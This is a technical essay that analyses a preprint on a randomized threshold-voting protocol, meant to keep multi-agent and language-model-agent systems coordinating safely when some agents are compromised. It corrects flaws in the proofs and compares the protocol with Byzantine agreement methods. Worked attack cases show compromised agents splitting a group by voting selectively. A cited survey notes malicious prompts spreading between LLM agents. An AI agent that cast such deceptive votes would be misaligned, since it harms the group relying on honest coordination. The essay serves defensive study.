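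For the proof, let Aᵣ be the number of willing agents that vote yes in round r, so that A₀ = S. The attackers can add from 0 to t votes to each agent's count, and the number can differ between agents, but they can't remove a benign agent's vote. Every count of round r's votes therefore lies between Aᵣ and Aᵣ + t. The rest of the proof depends on how many agents are willing at the start.

If S is less than k, nobody can count more than k − 1 + t votes after round 0. That is one short of the threshold, so every willing agent drops out in round 1. Nobody acts, whatever the attackers do and whenever the voting ends, so false coordination is impossible in this case.

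If S is at least k + t, every willing agent counts at least k + t votes even if all the attackers vote no. They all stay in, so each later count is just as high, and in the last round they all count more than enough votes to act. As before, this outcome doesn't depend on chance or on what the attackers do. Consistency follows from the same argument, provided that n is at least k + t.

The risk arises only when k ≤ S ≤ k + t − 1. In this range, the willing agents need some of the attackers' votes to stay in, so the attackers can decide separately for each agent whether it stays or drops out. They can keep the whole group in for as many rounds as they like, or remove agents gradually. This is safe while at least k agents remain, because if voting stops then, each of them counts at least k votes and they all act. It is also safe if the attackers remove everyone at once.

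The group is in danger when some willing agents are left, but fewer than k. If voting stops then, the attackers can add enough votes for one or more of these agents to reach k and act. If there is another round, no agent can count more than k − 1 + t votes, so all the willing agents drop out. The group is therefore exposed for only one round after falling below k, and mis-coordination requires that round to be the last.

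The attackers choose which round that is without knowing L. As voting proceeds, they learn only that the last round has not come yet. Under any fixed plan, they therefore leave the group exposed at one round r, if voting gets that far, and succeed with probability at most P(L = r). If they pick the round at random, their chance of success is an average of these probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest.

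Waiting does not improve the attackers' odds. Suppose L is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. If the voting reaches round 5, the attackers know it is the last round and an attack then is sure to work, but the voting gets that far only one time in five. The voting has a three-in-five chance of reaching round 3, and an attack in that round then has a one-in-three chance of success, so its overall chance is also one in five.

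With more attackers, more values of S are at risk. Suppose there are two attackers and k is still three, so an agent needs five votes to stay in. Groups of three and four willing agents are now vulnerable. The attackers can reduce a group of four to three in one round and to two in the next. The remaining two can count at most four votes, so they will drop out in the following round. Removing agents gradually gives the attackers more control over when the group is exposed, but doesn't make the exposure last longer.

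The final count contributes less than one might expect. The bound would still hold if every agent left in after round L simply acted, because the argument about the exposed round would be the same. The count does make the attack a little harder. At least k − t willing agents must remain for it to work, since a smaller group can't reach k votes even with every attacker's support. The rule against returning isn't essential to the bound either. Once fewer than k agents vote yes, no count can reach k + t, so an agent that had dropped out could not get back in anyway. (Both points follow from the proof, though Mao and colleagues do not make them.)

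### Slips in the printed proof

The proof in the preprint's appendix takes the same approach but contains several mistakes. It divides the vulnerable situations into two cases. In Case 1, at least k but fewer than k + t agents are still in. Case 2 is printed as "≤ k" but should read "fewer than k". As printed, the cases overlap when exactly k agents remain, and the lemma that everyone drops out after the group enters Case 2 is false. In the six-agent example, three agents and a yes vote from the attacker make four, so all three can stay in.

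The next step in the proof is that all the remaining agents act if the last round falls in Case 1. The following sentence repeats this word for word for Case 2, where it is wrong. With fewer than k agents left, whether any of them acts depends on the attackers' votes, and if any does, the result is mis-coordination. The proof covers this possibility a few lines later, so the repeated sentence can be deleted.

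The proof gives the wrong reason even for Case 1. The remaining agents all act because there are already k of them without the attackers. The proof instead adds the number of attackers to the number of remaining agents and treats the total as at least k votes whatever the attackers send, which is wrong because attackers can vote no. The lemma about Case 2 also has a wrong index, since the number of agents falls to zero in the *following* round.

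None of these slips affects the theorem's bound on mis-coordination. A more serious problem is that Theorem 1 sets no lower limit on n. If n is less than k + t, the attackers can vote no and make every benign agent drop out even when all the benign agents are willing. That violates Consistency, so the protocol solves the imperfect problem only when n ≥ k + t.

The notation can also mislead readers who compare the proof with the rest of the paper. In the discussion of single-round voting, λ is the entire threshold, such as four or five votes, but in the protocol it is only the margin above k. In the main text, the first round comes after the first broadcast, whereas in the appendix that broadcast is the first round.

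### Two, three and four willing agents

In the six-agent example, k is three and t is one, so an agent needs four votes to stay in and three to act at the end. Agent 6 is the attacker.

With two willing agents, the attacker's best attempt is to vote yes to both. Each agent then counts three votes after the first broadcast, which would have been enough to act on. But at least one round with the higher threshold always comes before anyone acts, so both agents drop out in round 1, leaving nobody to act if that is the last round.

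With four willing agents, the attacker's best attempt is to vote no to all of them. In every round, each still counts four votes and stays in. At the end, each has four votes and needs only three, so all four act. Voting yes to some and no to others doesn't change the outcome, because a count of five has the same effect as a count of four.

The vulnerable case has three willing agents, labeled 1, 2 and 3 here. Suppose the attacker bets that round 2 will be the last.

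In round 0, the three willing agents vote yes, and so does the attacker. Each willing agent counts four votes, so in round 1 they all vote yes again. The attacker now votes yes to agents 1 and 2 but no to agent 3. If voting continues, agents 1 and 2 have the four votes they need, but agent 3 has only three and drops out. In round 2, agents 1 and 2 vote yes, and the attacker votes yes to both of them. Each counts three votes. What happens depends on when the voting stops:

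| Last round | Final count | Willing agents that act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1 and 2 count four votes, agent 3 counts three | 3 |
| 2 | Agents 1 and 2 count three votes, agent 3 is out | 2 (mis-coordination) |
| 3 or later | All three are out by round 3 | 0 |

If voting ends one round earlier than the attacker hoped, agent 3 acts with the others because three votes are enough at the end. If it continues one round longer, agents 1 and 2 need four votes but have only three, so they drop out.

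The attacker has to leave exactly two agents in. If it dropped both agent 2 and agent 3 in the same round, agent 1 would be alone and could count at most two votes, its own and the attacker's, which is too few to act on even in the last round. Isolating a single agent, the most effective attack on a one-round vote, therefore doesn't work here.

The attacker can also choose the outcome with certainty. The three agents act if it always votes yes, and give up if it votes no to all of them in any round before the last. Both results satisfy agreement. The three willing agents are enough for the task, but they can act only if the attacker votes for them at least once. Without its vote, each of them counts three in round 1 and drops out. The protocol can't distinguish three willing agents and a silent attacker from two willing agents, a lying attacker and an unwilling sixth agent, so it treats the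 group as too small.

Mao and colleagues diagram the possible attacks on this example, grouped by the round in which they take effect. Each attack that can succeed works for only one value of L.

### When the last round must still be secret

The attacker in the example does its damage in round 1, when it votes no to agent 3, but benefits only if voting stops after round 2. Therefore, no attacker may learn that round r is the last until the attackers have sent all their votes for round r − 1.

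After that, the secret no longer matters. The votes from round r − 1 determine which agents are still in during round r. If at least k agents are still in, they will all act regardless of what the attackers send them. If none is in, the attackers have nobody left to mislead. If between one and k − 1 agents remain, the attackers have already gambled, and they would send the same votes in round r whether or not they knew it was the last, because false votes do them no harm if it isn't.

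Mao and colleagues specify that the number of rounds, L, remains hidden until the last round arrives. This is late enough if "arrives" means after the votes from the previous round are in. If L were announced one round earlier, then with three willing agents the attacker could vote yes to keep all of them in, wait for the announcement, and then drop one. This attack would succeed every time, however randomly L was chosen.

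Rabin's method splits each secret bit into pieces to control when the bit is revealed. A process hands out its piece only after it has finished collecting votes. The attackers have too few pieces to reveal the bit themselves, so they have to wait until a benign process releases another one, and by then it is too late to change the votes that matter. In the imperfect problem, each round's bit would indicate whether that round is the last, and agents would release their pieces once all the votes from the previous round had arrived.

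Mao and colleagues say they implement their randomizer in a similar way. Rabin's dealer is a trusted third party, although they describe his protocol as not needing one. Agents from different manufacturers may have difficulty finding a dealer they all trust.

The benign agents must also all receive the same bit. Suppose three willing agents are still in, but agent 1 wrongly believes that the voting is over. It counts at least three votes and acts, while the other two wait for another round. The attacker can then vote no and make those two drop out, leaving agent 1 on its own. The theorem assumes that this can't happen. An attacker that could send agents different random bits would not need to guess the last round.

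### An older problem with the same solution

Before Mao and colleagues, Varghese and Lynch (1992) had protected a joint decision by hiding a random number from an adversary. Their paper, *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, addresses the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978. In this problem all the processes are honest, but any message may get lost. The processes must all decide 0 if any of them starts with 0, and all decide 1 if every process starts with 1 and every message arrives. No method without randomness can guarantee agreement within a fixed number of rounds.

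*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) explains why the randomized method works in terms of what the processes know. One process rolls a die with as many sides as there are rounds and attaches the result to its messages. Each process keeps track of its "information level". Roughly, a process moves up a level when it learns everyone's starting value, again when it learns that everyone else knows these values too, and so on. Lost messages keep some processes at lower levels, but the processes can disagree only if the die shows one particular level. The adversary chooses which messages are lost without seeing the die, so with R rounds the chance of disagreement is at most 1/R.

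The hidden die corresponds to the hidden last round, and the one bad level corresponds to the one round in which the group is exposed. In both cases the adversary can always create a gap between the honest participants, but the gap is narrow and the adversary has to guess where to put it. If L is equally likely to be any number from 1 to R, Theorem 1 gives the same limit of 1/R.

The two problems need different ways of hiding the number. In coordinated attack, the adversary can destroy messages but can't read them, so the result of the die roll can be sent with the ordinary messages. In the imperfect problem, the attackers are members of the group and would read it, so Mao and colleagues need a separate randomizer.

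Varghese and Lynch also showed that no method for coordinated attack can reduce the risk below 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this limit to 1/R, so the original method is the best possible. The limit does not apply to the imperfect problem because it depends on an adversary that can cut every link, and messages between benign agents in the imperfect problem always arrive. If N ≥ 3t + 1 and n ≥ k + t, interactive consistency removes the risk of mis-coordination.

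## How many compromised agents and how many rounds

Mao and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the imperfect problem with a graph in which protocols for the classic problem become infeasible when more than 33% of the agents are compromised, while the voting protocol works with up to 50%. The compromised share must stay below each limit, and how close it can get to 50% depends on how many agents the task needs.

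### Where the 50% comes from

The voting protocol solves the imperfect problem only if n ≥ k + t. Since N = n + t, this condition is the same as

t ≤ (N − k)/2.

The compromised share can therefore be at most one half minus k/(2N), which is close to one half only if k is tiny compared with N. If the task needs a third of the agents, the limit is one third, as in the classic problem, and it falls to one quarter if the task needs half.

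The graph accompanies an example task with four participants. Tolerating a compromised share p in such a task takes at least 4/(1 − 2p) agents, which is 12 for a third, 20 for 40%, 40 for 45% and 200 for 49%. Classic protocols also need larger groups as the share of traitors approaches their limit, but ten generals can tolerate three traitors, whatever the task.

The smallest possible group is k + 2t for the voting protocol and 3t + 1 for the classic problem with unsigned messages:

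| k | t | Voting protocol: agents | Compromised share | Classic problem: agents | Compromised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 33% | 7 | 29% |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 42% | 16 | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25% | 16 | 31% |

When ten agents must act together, the voting protocol needs four more agents than the classic problem. It needs fewer only if k ≤ t, meaning there are at least as many attackers as participants the task requires. Mao and colleagues' statement that their protocol "demands less redundancy" is true only in that case.

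The 33% limit also applies only to unsigned messages. Lamport points out in his note on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues that 2t + 1 agents are enough for the classic problem if messages are signed. The limit for the classic problem is then also 50%, and it doesn't depend on k.

The preprint's appendix gives the two conditions behind the graph, and both are misprinted. As printed, the condition for the imperfect problem requires the attackers to outnumber the benign agents by more than k. Swapping the two groups gives n > k + t, which still requires one more agent than necessary. The condition for the classic problem uses the proportion of benign agents where it should use the number of attackers.

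Meeting the definition with nearly half the agents compromised is also of limited use, because the attackers can still block an action that enough agents are willing to take. Suppose 49 of 100 agents are compromised and the task needs two agents. There are 51 benign agents, exactly k + t, so the group is sure to act if all 51 are willing. If one of them is unwilling, the attackers can stop the action by voting no, even though 50 benign agents are willing. If only half of the n benign agents are usually willing, the group can count on acting only if n/2 ≥ k + t. This means t ≤ (N − 2k)/3, which is again less than a third of all agents.

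Mao and colleagues' simulations also stay well below 50%. By their description, at most one agent in four is compromised in any of the eight environments.

### Why fewer benign agents are not enough

When k is at least 2, the definition implies that any protocol needs n ≥ k + t, because attackers can pose as willing agents. Mao and colleagues do not address this point.

Suppose a group of six agents now has two attackers and a task that needs three agents. That leaves four benign agents, one fewer than k + t. Agents 1 to 4 are benign and willing, while agents 5 and 6 are attackers that behave exactly like honest unwilling agents. Consistency requires at least three of agents 1 to 4 to act.

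Now suppose agents 5 and 6 really are honest and unwilling, while agents 3 and 4 are attackers that behave exactly like honest willing agents. Agents 1 and 2 receive the same messages as before, so they must make the same decisions. At least one of them acted before, so at least one acts now. But only two agents are willing and the task needs three, so this is mis-coordination.

The same swap works for any n below k + t. Suppose all n benign agents are willing and one of them acts. If n is greater than t, then t of the other willing agents could instead be attackers in disguise, and the agents that seemed unwilling could be honest. Only n − t agents would then be truly willing, which is fewer than k, yet the chosen agent would still act. If n is t or less, attackers could replace all the other willing agents, and the chosen agent would act alone.

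Signatures don't help, because the attackers sign only their own messages. Extra rounds don't help either, because the attackers can keep pretending. Even a randomized protocol can't make the risk small. If at least k of the n agents act in nearly all cases of the first situation, some agent must act in at least roughly k/n of those cases. The attackers can single out that agent, and it will act just as often in the second situation.

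This result counts in favor of the voting protocol, which works with the smallest group that any protocol could. It also means that the classic problem is not a special case of the imperfect one. The closest version has k = n, but it is unsolvable with even one attacker, because the condition n ≥ n + t is then false. The classic problem remains solvable because generals can join an attack even if they are unwilling.

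### Agreement without the risk

Interactive consistency, with a threshold of k + t votes on the common list, solves the imperfect problem with certainty if N ≥ 3t + 1 and n ≥ k + t. Signatures remove the first condition, because Pease and colleagues proved that agents who sign their messages can reach interactive consistency however many of them are faulty. No protocol can avoid the second condition when k is at least 2. A signed version of the 1980 method therefore solves the imperfect problem with no chance of failure in every case where the voting protocol can solve it.

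Without signatures, the result depends on k. If k is greater than t, then k + 2t is at least 3t + 1, so any group large enough for the imperfect problem is also large enough for interactive consistency. The voting protocol therefore tolerates more attackers only when k ≤ t and the messages are unsigned. With k = 2 and t = 5, for example, its advantage covers groups of 12 to 15 agents. Smaller groups are beyond any protocol, and groups of 16 or more can use interactive consistency. (Mao and colleagues do not make this comparison.)

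Within that range, the voting protocol achieves something new: it exceeds the one-third limit on compromised agents by accepting a small risk of failure. Lamport similarly exceeded the limit in the weak problem by accepting approximate solutions.

Outside that range, the voting protocol can only be better by using fewer rounds or messages. Interactive consistency takes t + 1 rounds, including the first exchange of votes. With five attackers, it takes six rounds and has no risk, whereas the voting protocol still has a one in five risk after its first broadcast and five further rounds. But for 20 agents and five attackers, the last round of the original recursive procedure for interactive consistency can involve about 390 million relayed votes, while a round of the voting protocol never takes more than 380. The signed protocol by Dolev and Strong needs far fewer messages than the recursive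 procedure.

The voting protocol is also simpler. Mao and colleagues want to give it to language-model agents as a short instruction in the prompt, and a procedure with more steps might confuse more agents and so increase t. This is a reasonable argument for voting if the agents have to do the counting themselves, but it is weaker if they can call ordinary software, which can reliably follow the rules for relaying and signing messages.

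### Rounds and risk

If the last round, L, is equally likely to be any round from 1 to R, the risk of mis-coordination is at most 1/R by Theorem 1. A maximum of 5 rounds limits the risk to 20%, 20 rounds to 5% and 100 rounds to 1%. Halving the limit takes twice as many rounds. A vote lasts about half the maximum on average, or 50.5 rounds when the limit is 1%.

Attackers can achieve this risk whenever the number of willing agents is in the vulnerable range, from k to k + t − 1.

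Mao and colleagues describe the randomizer as drawing one bit per round, which shows whether the voting is over. If each bit ends the voting with the same probability q, the number of rounds follows a geometric distribution:

P(L = r) = q(1 − q)^(r − 1).

The most likely last round is then the first, so the risk is q and the voting lasts 1/q rounds on average. A fair coin gives a risk of 50%. Reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds on average, almost twice as many as the uniform draw at the same risk, and the number of rounds has no fixed maximum. To produce a uniform draw from five rounds, the bits must end the voting with probabilities of 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 in successive rounds.

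The uniform draw is the best choice for a given maximum number of rounds. Five probabilities that add up to one can't all be below a fifth, so no distribution over five rounds can reduce the guaranteed risk below 20%. Mao and colleagues set the maximum to five rounds in all their simulations with learning agents. The "high level of confidence" in Theorem 1 is therefore at most 80% in those simulations, for each vote in the vulnerable range.

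The risk of failure grows with the number of votes. If each vote independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m votes is 1 − (1 − p)^m. This chance passes 50% after 69 votes if p is 1%, and reaches 59% after four votes if p is 20%. To keep the total risk over 100 votes to 1%, the agents would have to allow up to 10,000 rounds per vote. These figures assume that the number of willing agents is in the vulnerable range every time. Votes in which it falls outside that range add no risk, and the attackers cannot change how many benign agents are willing.

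Mao and colleagues argue that extra rounds require little work compared with the rest of a learning system, because in each round an agent only sends one bit to each of the others and compares a count with a threshold. They also say that real systems often take several rounds to communicate one piece of content anyway.

They are right that voting requires little data, since twenty agents voting for 100 rounds exchange less than five kilobytes. But it can take a long time, because each synchronous round has to last as long as the slowest permitted message. If that is a tenth of a second, 100 rounds take ten seconds, which is too long for cars approaching a junction. Language models writing a reply in every round could take far longer. The simulations with learning agents do not include this delay, because the whole vote takes place within a single time step.

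### Reducing the risk faster

Randomized protocols for the classic problem also use a common coin, but their risk falls much faster. In *Round-Optimal Byzantine Agreement*, Ghinea, Goyal and Liu-Zhang describe a method by Fitzi, Liu-Zhang and Loss that works in three steps:

1. The agents exchange messages until each holds a position on a scale from 0 to m. Agents that all started with 0 end up at 0, and agents that all started with 1 end up at m. Otherwise, the benign agents' positions differ by at most one.
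2. A common coin cuts the scale at one of the m gaps between neighbouring positions.
3. Agents below the cut choose 0, and agents above it choose 1.

The benign agents disagree only if the cut falls in the one gap, out of m, that lies between them, so the risk is 1/m. The voting protocol works similarly, with possible last rounds in place of gaps, but each extra round of voting adds only one possible last round, while each extra round of the classic method doubles the number of gaps. The classic method therefore takes r + 1 rounds to reduce the risk to 2^−r when fewer than a third of the agents are compromised.

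Agents in the imperfect problem can use this method directly, although neither paper suggests it. The agents vote once, as in the first broadcast of the voting protocol. Each benign agent, willing or not, then sets a bit to 1 if it has counted at least k + t votes, and to 0 otherwise. The agents run the classic protocol on these bits, and the willing ones act if the result is 1.

If fewer than k agents are willing, no benign agent can count k + t votes, so all their bits are 0 and nobody acts. If at least k + t are willing, all the bits are 1 and all the willing agents act. If the number is in between, the bits may differ, but as long as the benign agents agree on a result, either all the willing agents act or none does. Both outcomes are safe because at least k agents are willing. The only risk is that the classic protocol fails to reach agreement.

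| Rounds after the first vote | Risk with the voting protocol | Risk with one vote followed by classic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 524,288 |

Getting the risk below 1% takes eight rounds instead of more than 100. The combination requires N ≥ 3t + 1 as well as n ≥ k + t, so it can't replace the voting protocol in the range where only voting works. When between a third and a half of the agents are compromised, a signed version can be used, which takes about 50% more rounds.

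Even faster methods exist. Earlier researchers proved that, when the attackers make up a fixed share of the group, any r-round protocol for classic agreement fails with probability at least (c·r)^−r, for some constant c. Ghinea and colleagues achieve this rate, apart from the constant, in 3r + 1 rounds. In their protocol, agents repeatedly exchange numbers, discard the extremes and average the rest. If an attacker creates a difference between the numbers the benign agents use, it exposes itself and they all ignore it from then on, so each attacker can interfere only once. The longer the protocol runs, the fewer attackers are available to interfere in each step, so the benign agents' numbers converge by a larger factor per step.

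### Whether the risk has to fall slowly

In randomized coordinated attack, no protocol can get the risk below 1/R. The proof by Lehnherr and Rajsbaum shows why.

Suppose every process starts with 1. If no messages arrive, a process must decide 0, because it can't rule out that another process started with 0. If every message arrives, it must decide 1. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum connect these two cases by a chain of situations with more and more messages delivered, in which some process can't tell each situation from the next. A process has the same chance of deciding 1 in two situations that look identical to it. Within one situation, two processes' chances can differ by at most ε, the permitted risk of disagreement. So along the chain, a process's chance of deciding 1 rises by at most ε at a time. It must go from 0 to 1 in R such steps, so ε must be at least 1/R.

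This argument relies on an adversary that can destroy every message, which the attackers in the imperfect problem can't do. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a more reliable network in which at least one message arrives in every round. Their proof then shows only that the risk must be at least a constant times 3^−R, a bound that becomes tiny within a few rounds.

In the imperfect problem, combining one vote with classic agreement reduces the risk to well below 1/R for groups with N ≥ 3t + 1. It is not known whether another protocol could reduce the risk faster for the smaller groups that only the voting protocol can handle.

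### What the guarantee assumes

Ghinea and colleagues obtain their common coin, a shared source of randomness, from a trusted setup for threshold signatures, which the agents can produce only by working together. But agents with this setup can also have ordinary signatures, and interactive consistency with signatures solves the problem without any risk.

*Round-Optimal Byzantine Agreement without Trusted Setup* (Ghinea, Klasovitá and Liu-Zhang, 2026) removes the need for a trusted setup in two cases. One protocol works when fewer than a third of the agents are compromised, and the other allows almost half but needs signatures and a public directory of keys. Neither covers unsigned messages with a third or more of the agents compromised, which is where the voting protocol has its advantage. A trusted outside source of random bits would cover that case, but if the agents can all trust an outside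 party, they could instead send it their votes and let it announce whether there are at least k + t. That would need no randomness and only one vote.

The voting protocol, like the classic ones, is synchronous, meaning every vote must arrive before the next round begins. An honest vote that arrives late counts as a no, so some willing agents may drop out while others stay in, even if the attackers do nothing.

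Poor timing also weakens the randomizer. Suppose a fast agent finishes a round and asks for the next bit while a slow agent is still waiting for votes. The attackers may learn from that bit that the coming round is the last, which the protocol is supposed to hide from them. They can then use this information to choose what to tell the slow agent.

**A complete network with known members.** Every agent must be able to reach every other, and all must count votes from the same list of members. *Cobalt*, a paper on governing open networks, argues that parties with their own beliefs and motives can't be guaranteed to agree on such a list. Opening the group to anyone would allow a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many, and each false identity would count as another attacker with its own vote. Mao and colleagues consider temporary groups of agents from different manufacturers, which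 may find it hard to keep a reliable list of members.

**Unforgeable identities.** The receiver must know who sent each vote, or an attacker could vote in other agents' names. This requires less than signatures do, because the receiver doesn't have to prove the sender's identity to anyone else. But agents that can identify each other by public keys can usually sign messages too. Where faults are random rather than malicious, Pease and colleagues note that even simple codes can replace secure signatures if they scramble the data enough. The unsigned case is therefore easier to avoid than one would expect from the theory.

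**A known number of attackers.** *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard model fixes the number of compromised agents in advance, but in practice that number can grow. A malicious prompt may spread from agent to agent, or a compromised component may affect many agents at once. In the voting protocol, t has to include every agent compromised by the end of the vote.

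The survey goes too far in concluding that classical guarantees don't apply at all to networks of language-model agents, partly because these agents behave randomly and may go wrong gradually. The Byzantine model already allows a compromised agent to do anything, including behaving well for a while or making mistakes at random. But the guarantees don't hold if more than t agents are faulty, including benign agents that sometimes miscount.

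Underestimating t by even one can turn a small risk into certain failure. Suppose the six agents believe that only one is compromised, but two are. The task needs three willing agents, and only two are willing. If both attackers always vote yes, each willing agent counts four yes votes in every round and stays in. Both willing agents then act at the end and fail, and the attackers never have to guess which round is last.

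Overestimating t avoids this danger, but the agents need one more vote for each extra attacker they allow for. If they allow for two attackers when there is only one, it takes five willing agents to guarantee that they act, although three could do the job.

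## Lower thresholds and several targets

When the margin λ is t, attackers can block any group of fewer than k + t willing agents just by voting no. In an appendix to the preprint, Mao and colleagues consider lowering λ so that smaller groups can go ahead. They also extend the protocol to several targets at once, where the full margin is a greater drawback. Their AAMAS abstract covers neither subject.

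### What a lower margin costs

In the six-agent example (k = 3, t = 1), setting λ = 0 means an agent needs three votes to stay in and three to act. If three agents are willing, each counts at least three votes in every round, so all three act and the attacker can't stop them.

Now suppose only two agents are willing. The attacker votes yes to both in every round, so each counts three votes, stays in and finally acts. The task needed a third agent, so this is false coordination.

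The attackers don't have to guess when the voting will end, either. If λ is less than t, k − 1 willing agents and t attackers can cast the k + λ votes needed to stay in, so the attackers can keep an undersized group in the vote for as long as they like.

This also endangers some groups that are large enough. Suppose there are two attackers, k is still three and λ = 1, so an agent needs four votes to stay in. Three agents are willing. In the first broadcast, the attackers vote yes to agents 1 and 2 but no to agent 3, which counts three votes and drops out. From then on, agents 1 and 2 each count their own two votes plus the attackers' two, so they stay in to the end and act without agent 3.

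The worst that two attackers can do when k = 3 is as follows:

| Willing agents (S) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False coordination | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |
| 2 | False coordination | False coordination | Nobody acts |
| 3 | All act | Certain split | Split if they guess the last round |
| 4 | All act | All act | Split if they guess the last round |
| 5 or more | All act | All act | All act |

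Each column has two dangerous rows. In general, if k is greater than t, there are t dangerous group sizes whatever the margin, running from k + λ − t to k + λ − 1. A lower margin moves this range down without shrinking it, and it turns the attackers' gamble into a certainty. (Mao and colleagues do not work this out.)

A lower margin can still be worthwhile. With one attacker, lowering λ from 1 to 0 adds a success when exactly k agents are willing and a failure when exactly k − 1 are. If groups of k − 1 willing agents are twice as common as groups of k, the benefit of a success must be more than about twice the harm of a failure. Mao and colleagues point out that this harm can be hard to quantify, for example when agents that fail die instead of losing points. They also note that an aggressive protocol is good enough if more than k agents are usually willing.

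### Theorem 3 and what the agents would have to know

Theorem 3 gives a condition under which a lower margin is safe. If every benign agent, in every situation, receives at least t − λ fewer yes votes from the actual attackers than it would from attackers that always vote yes to everyone, then the protocol with threshold k + λ avoids failure with high probability.

Since t attackers can give an agent at most t votes, the condition means that no agent receives more than λ false votes. If fewer than k agents are willing, no agent can count more than k − 1 + λ votes, so all of them drop out. In effect, Theorem 3 is Theorem 1 with λ attackers instead of t.

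It is hard to see how the agents could know that this condition holds. An agent can count its votes but can't tell which are false. Past votes don't show that the condition will hold, because attackers can vote moderately until a false yes is worth casting. Even attackers that vote at random don't meet the condition. If two attackers each vote yes half the time, independently, both will support a given agent a quarter of the time. The condition has to hold in the worst case, so the theorem doesn't allow a λ below 2 for these attackers.

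Such knowledge would most plausibly come from knowing what kind of fault to expect. Suppose two agents may fail, but an engineer knows that one of them can only fall silent, as a sensor with a flat battery does. Only the other can then cast a false yes vote, so λ = 1 is safe. This argument doesn't work for an agent that an intruder has taken over. Mao and colleagues also designed the protocol to withstand attackers that the agents had never met, and choosing λ to suit the attackers seen so far partly defeats that purpose.

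### Random attackers

Mao and colleagues tested three margins against random attackers, described by a probability p from 0 to 1. They don't define p, but the results fit reading it as the chance that an attacker votes yes. If attackers never vote yes, a protocol with λ = 0 acts when at least k agents are willing. If two attackers always vote yes, a protocol with λ = 2 makes the same decisions, because the two false votes cancel the two extra votes it requires. These two cases score 0.460 and 0.461 in one table, and both score 0.052 in another.

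The second table gives the average reward per step for six benign agents, two attackers and a task that needs four agents. The last column is for a version in which different agents use different margins. These are some of its rows, with the averages over all eleven values of p:

| p | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ varies by agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
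| 0.7 | −0.026 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | −0.109 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| 1 | −0.191 | −0.087 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Average | −0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The theory predicts these large differences. When the attackers vote no, λ = 2 requires all six benign agents to be willing, which hardly ever happens, so the group earns nothing. When the attackers always vote yes, λ = 0 lets as few as two willing agents act, and the group loses heavily.

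Mao and colleagues conclude from the averages that varying λ is the most adaptive choice. But its average is only 0.002 higher than that of λ = 2, and the table has no error bars. In the same column, the reward falls from 0.002 at p = 0.3 to 0.000 at p = 0.4, although more yes votes should, if anything, help a cautious protocol. The whole difference between the averages could therefore be noise.

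The ranking also depends on a single row, p = 1. Without it, the averages are 0.010 for λ = 0, 0.012 for λ = 1, 0.002 for λ = 2 and 0.004 for the varying margin, so λ = 1 comes first. In the other table, λ = 0 has the best average, about 0.45, against 0.36 for λ = 1 and 0.24 for λ = 2. Together, the tables do support Mao and colleagues' more modest conclusion, elsewhere in the appendix, that the best margin depends on the task and the attackers. They provide little guidance for a group facing attackers that choose their votes to do damage.

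### One vote for each target

A group of predators may have several prey to choose from. In the version with m targets, each agent's observation is the number of the target it wants to pursue, or 0 if there is none. Each target has its own coordination threshold. The simplest method is to run a separate vote for each target.

This is safe but wasteful. A benign agent tells every other agent that it supports the same target. An attacker can tell each agent that it supports whichever target that agent prefers, so any target's apparent supporters may include all t attackers. With 40 benign agents, ten targets and a threshold of four for each, there are exactly enough agents to pursue all ten. If the group also contains two attackers, however, it needs six willing agents per target to be sure of going ahead, so it can be sure of only six targets. With λ = 1 it could be sure of eight.

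Mao and colleagues want to allow lower margins here by making it harder for attackers to tailor their messages. Their "dispersion defense" adds a step after the first broadcast:

1. Once all the first votes are in, the shared randomizer draws q random permutations of the agents.
2. For each sender, every agent looks up the messages that the sender addressed to q randomly chosen recipients, one for each permutation.
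3. If more than half of those messages name the same target, the agent takes that as the sender's vote. Otherwise it records a 0.

The shuffling doesn't affect an honest sender's vote, because an honest sender tells everyone the same thing. But an attacker no longer knows who will read which message, so to mislead the agents about a target, it has to name that target in about half of all its messages. That leaves few messages for other targets.

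Mao and colleagues do not explain how an agent obtains a message addressed to someone else. If the original recipients forward it, attackers can alter the copies that pass through them.

Sun et al., in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, had already used random sampling to defend against false messages. In their defence, an agent combines results from several random subsets of its incoming messages, and the robustness guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses. Their method samples the messages an agent receives, whereas the dispersion defence samples what each sender told other agents.

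### How many targets can fail

Theorem 2 limits the damage to 3t/λ targets, with high probability. The proofs of Theorems 2 and 3 appear to be swapped in the preprint. The argument about the number of targets follows Theorem 3, and the short argument about λ false votes is in the part on several targets.

An attacker sends N messages in the first broadcast, so it can name at most three targets in a third or more of them. The proof assumes that it can influence the votes on all three. For any other target, a randomly chosen message names it with a probability of at most 1/3 + t/N, where the extra t/N seems to allow for messages addressed to attackers. To be misled, an agent would have to find that target in at least half of its q samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample can stray from its average, makes this unlikely when q is large. Adding up the chances over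 all the agents, attackers and remaining targets gives

P(more than 3t/λ targets mis-coordinate) ≤ (m − 3) · t · k_max · exp(−2q(1/6 − t/N)²),

where k_max is the largest coordination threshold.

For 40 benign agents, two attackers, ten targets and k_max = 4, the right-hand side is about 0.00004 when q = 500. When q = 50 it is about 13.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The right-hand side first drops below 1 at q = 143. The formula also requires t/N to be below one sixth, since otherwise an attacker's target could appear in half the samples on average. A group of 42 can therefore have at most six attackers.

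Even when the bound holds, it permits many failures. With two attackers and λ = 1, six of the ten targets may mis-coordinate. Because λ is never greater than t, the bound can't fall below three, so the theorem is useful only when there are many targets.

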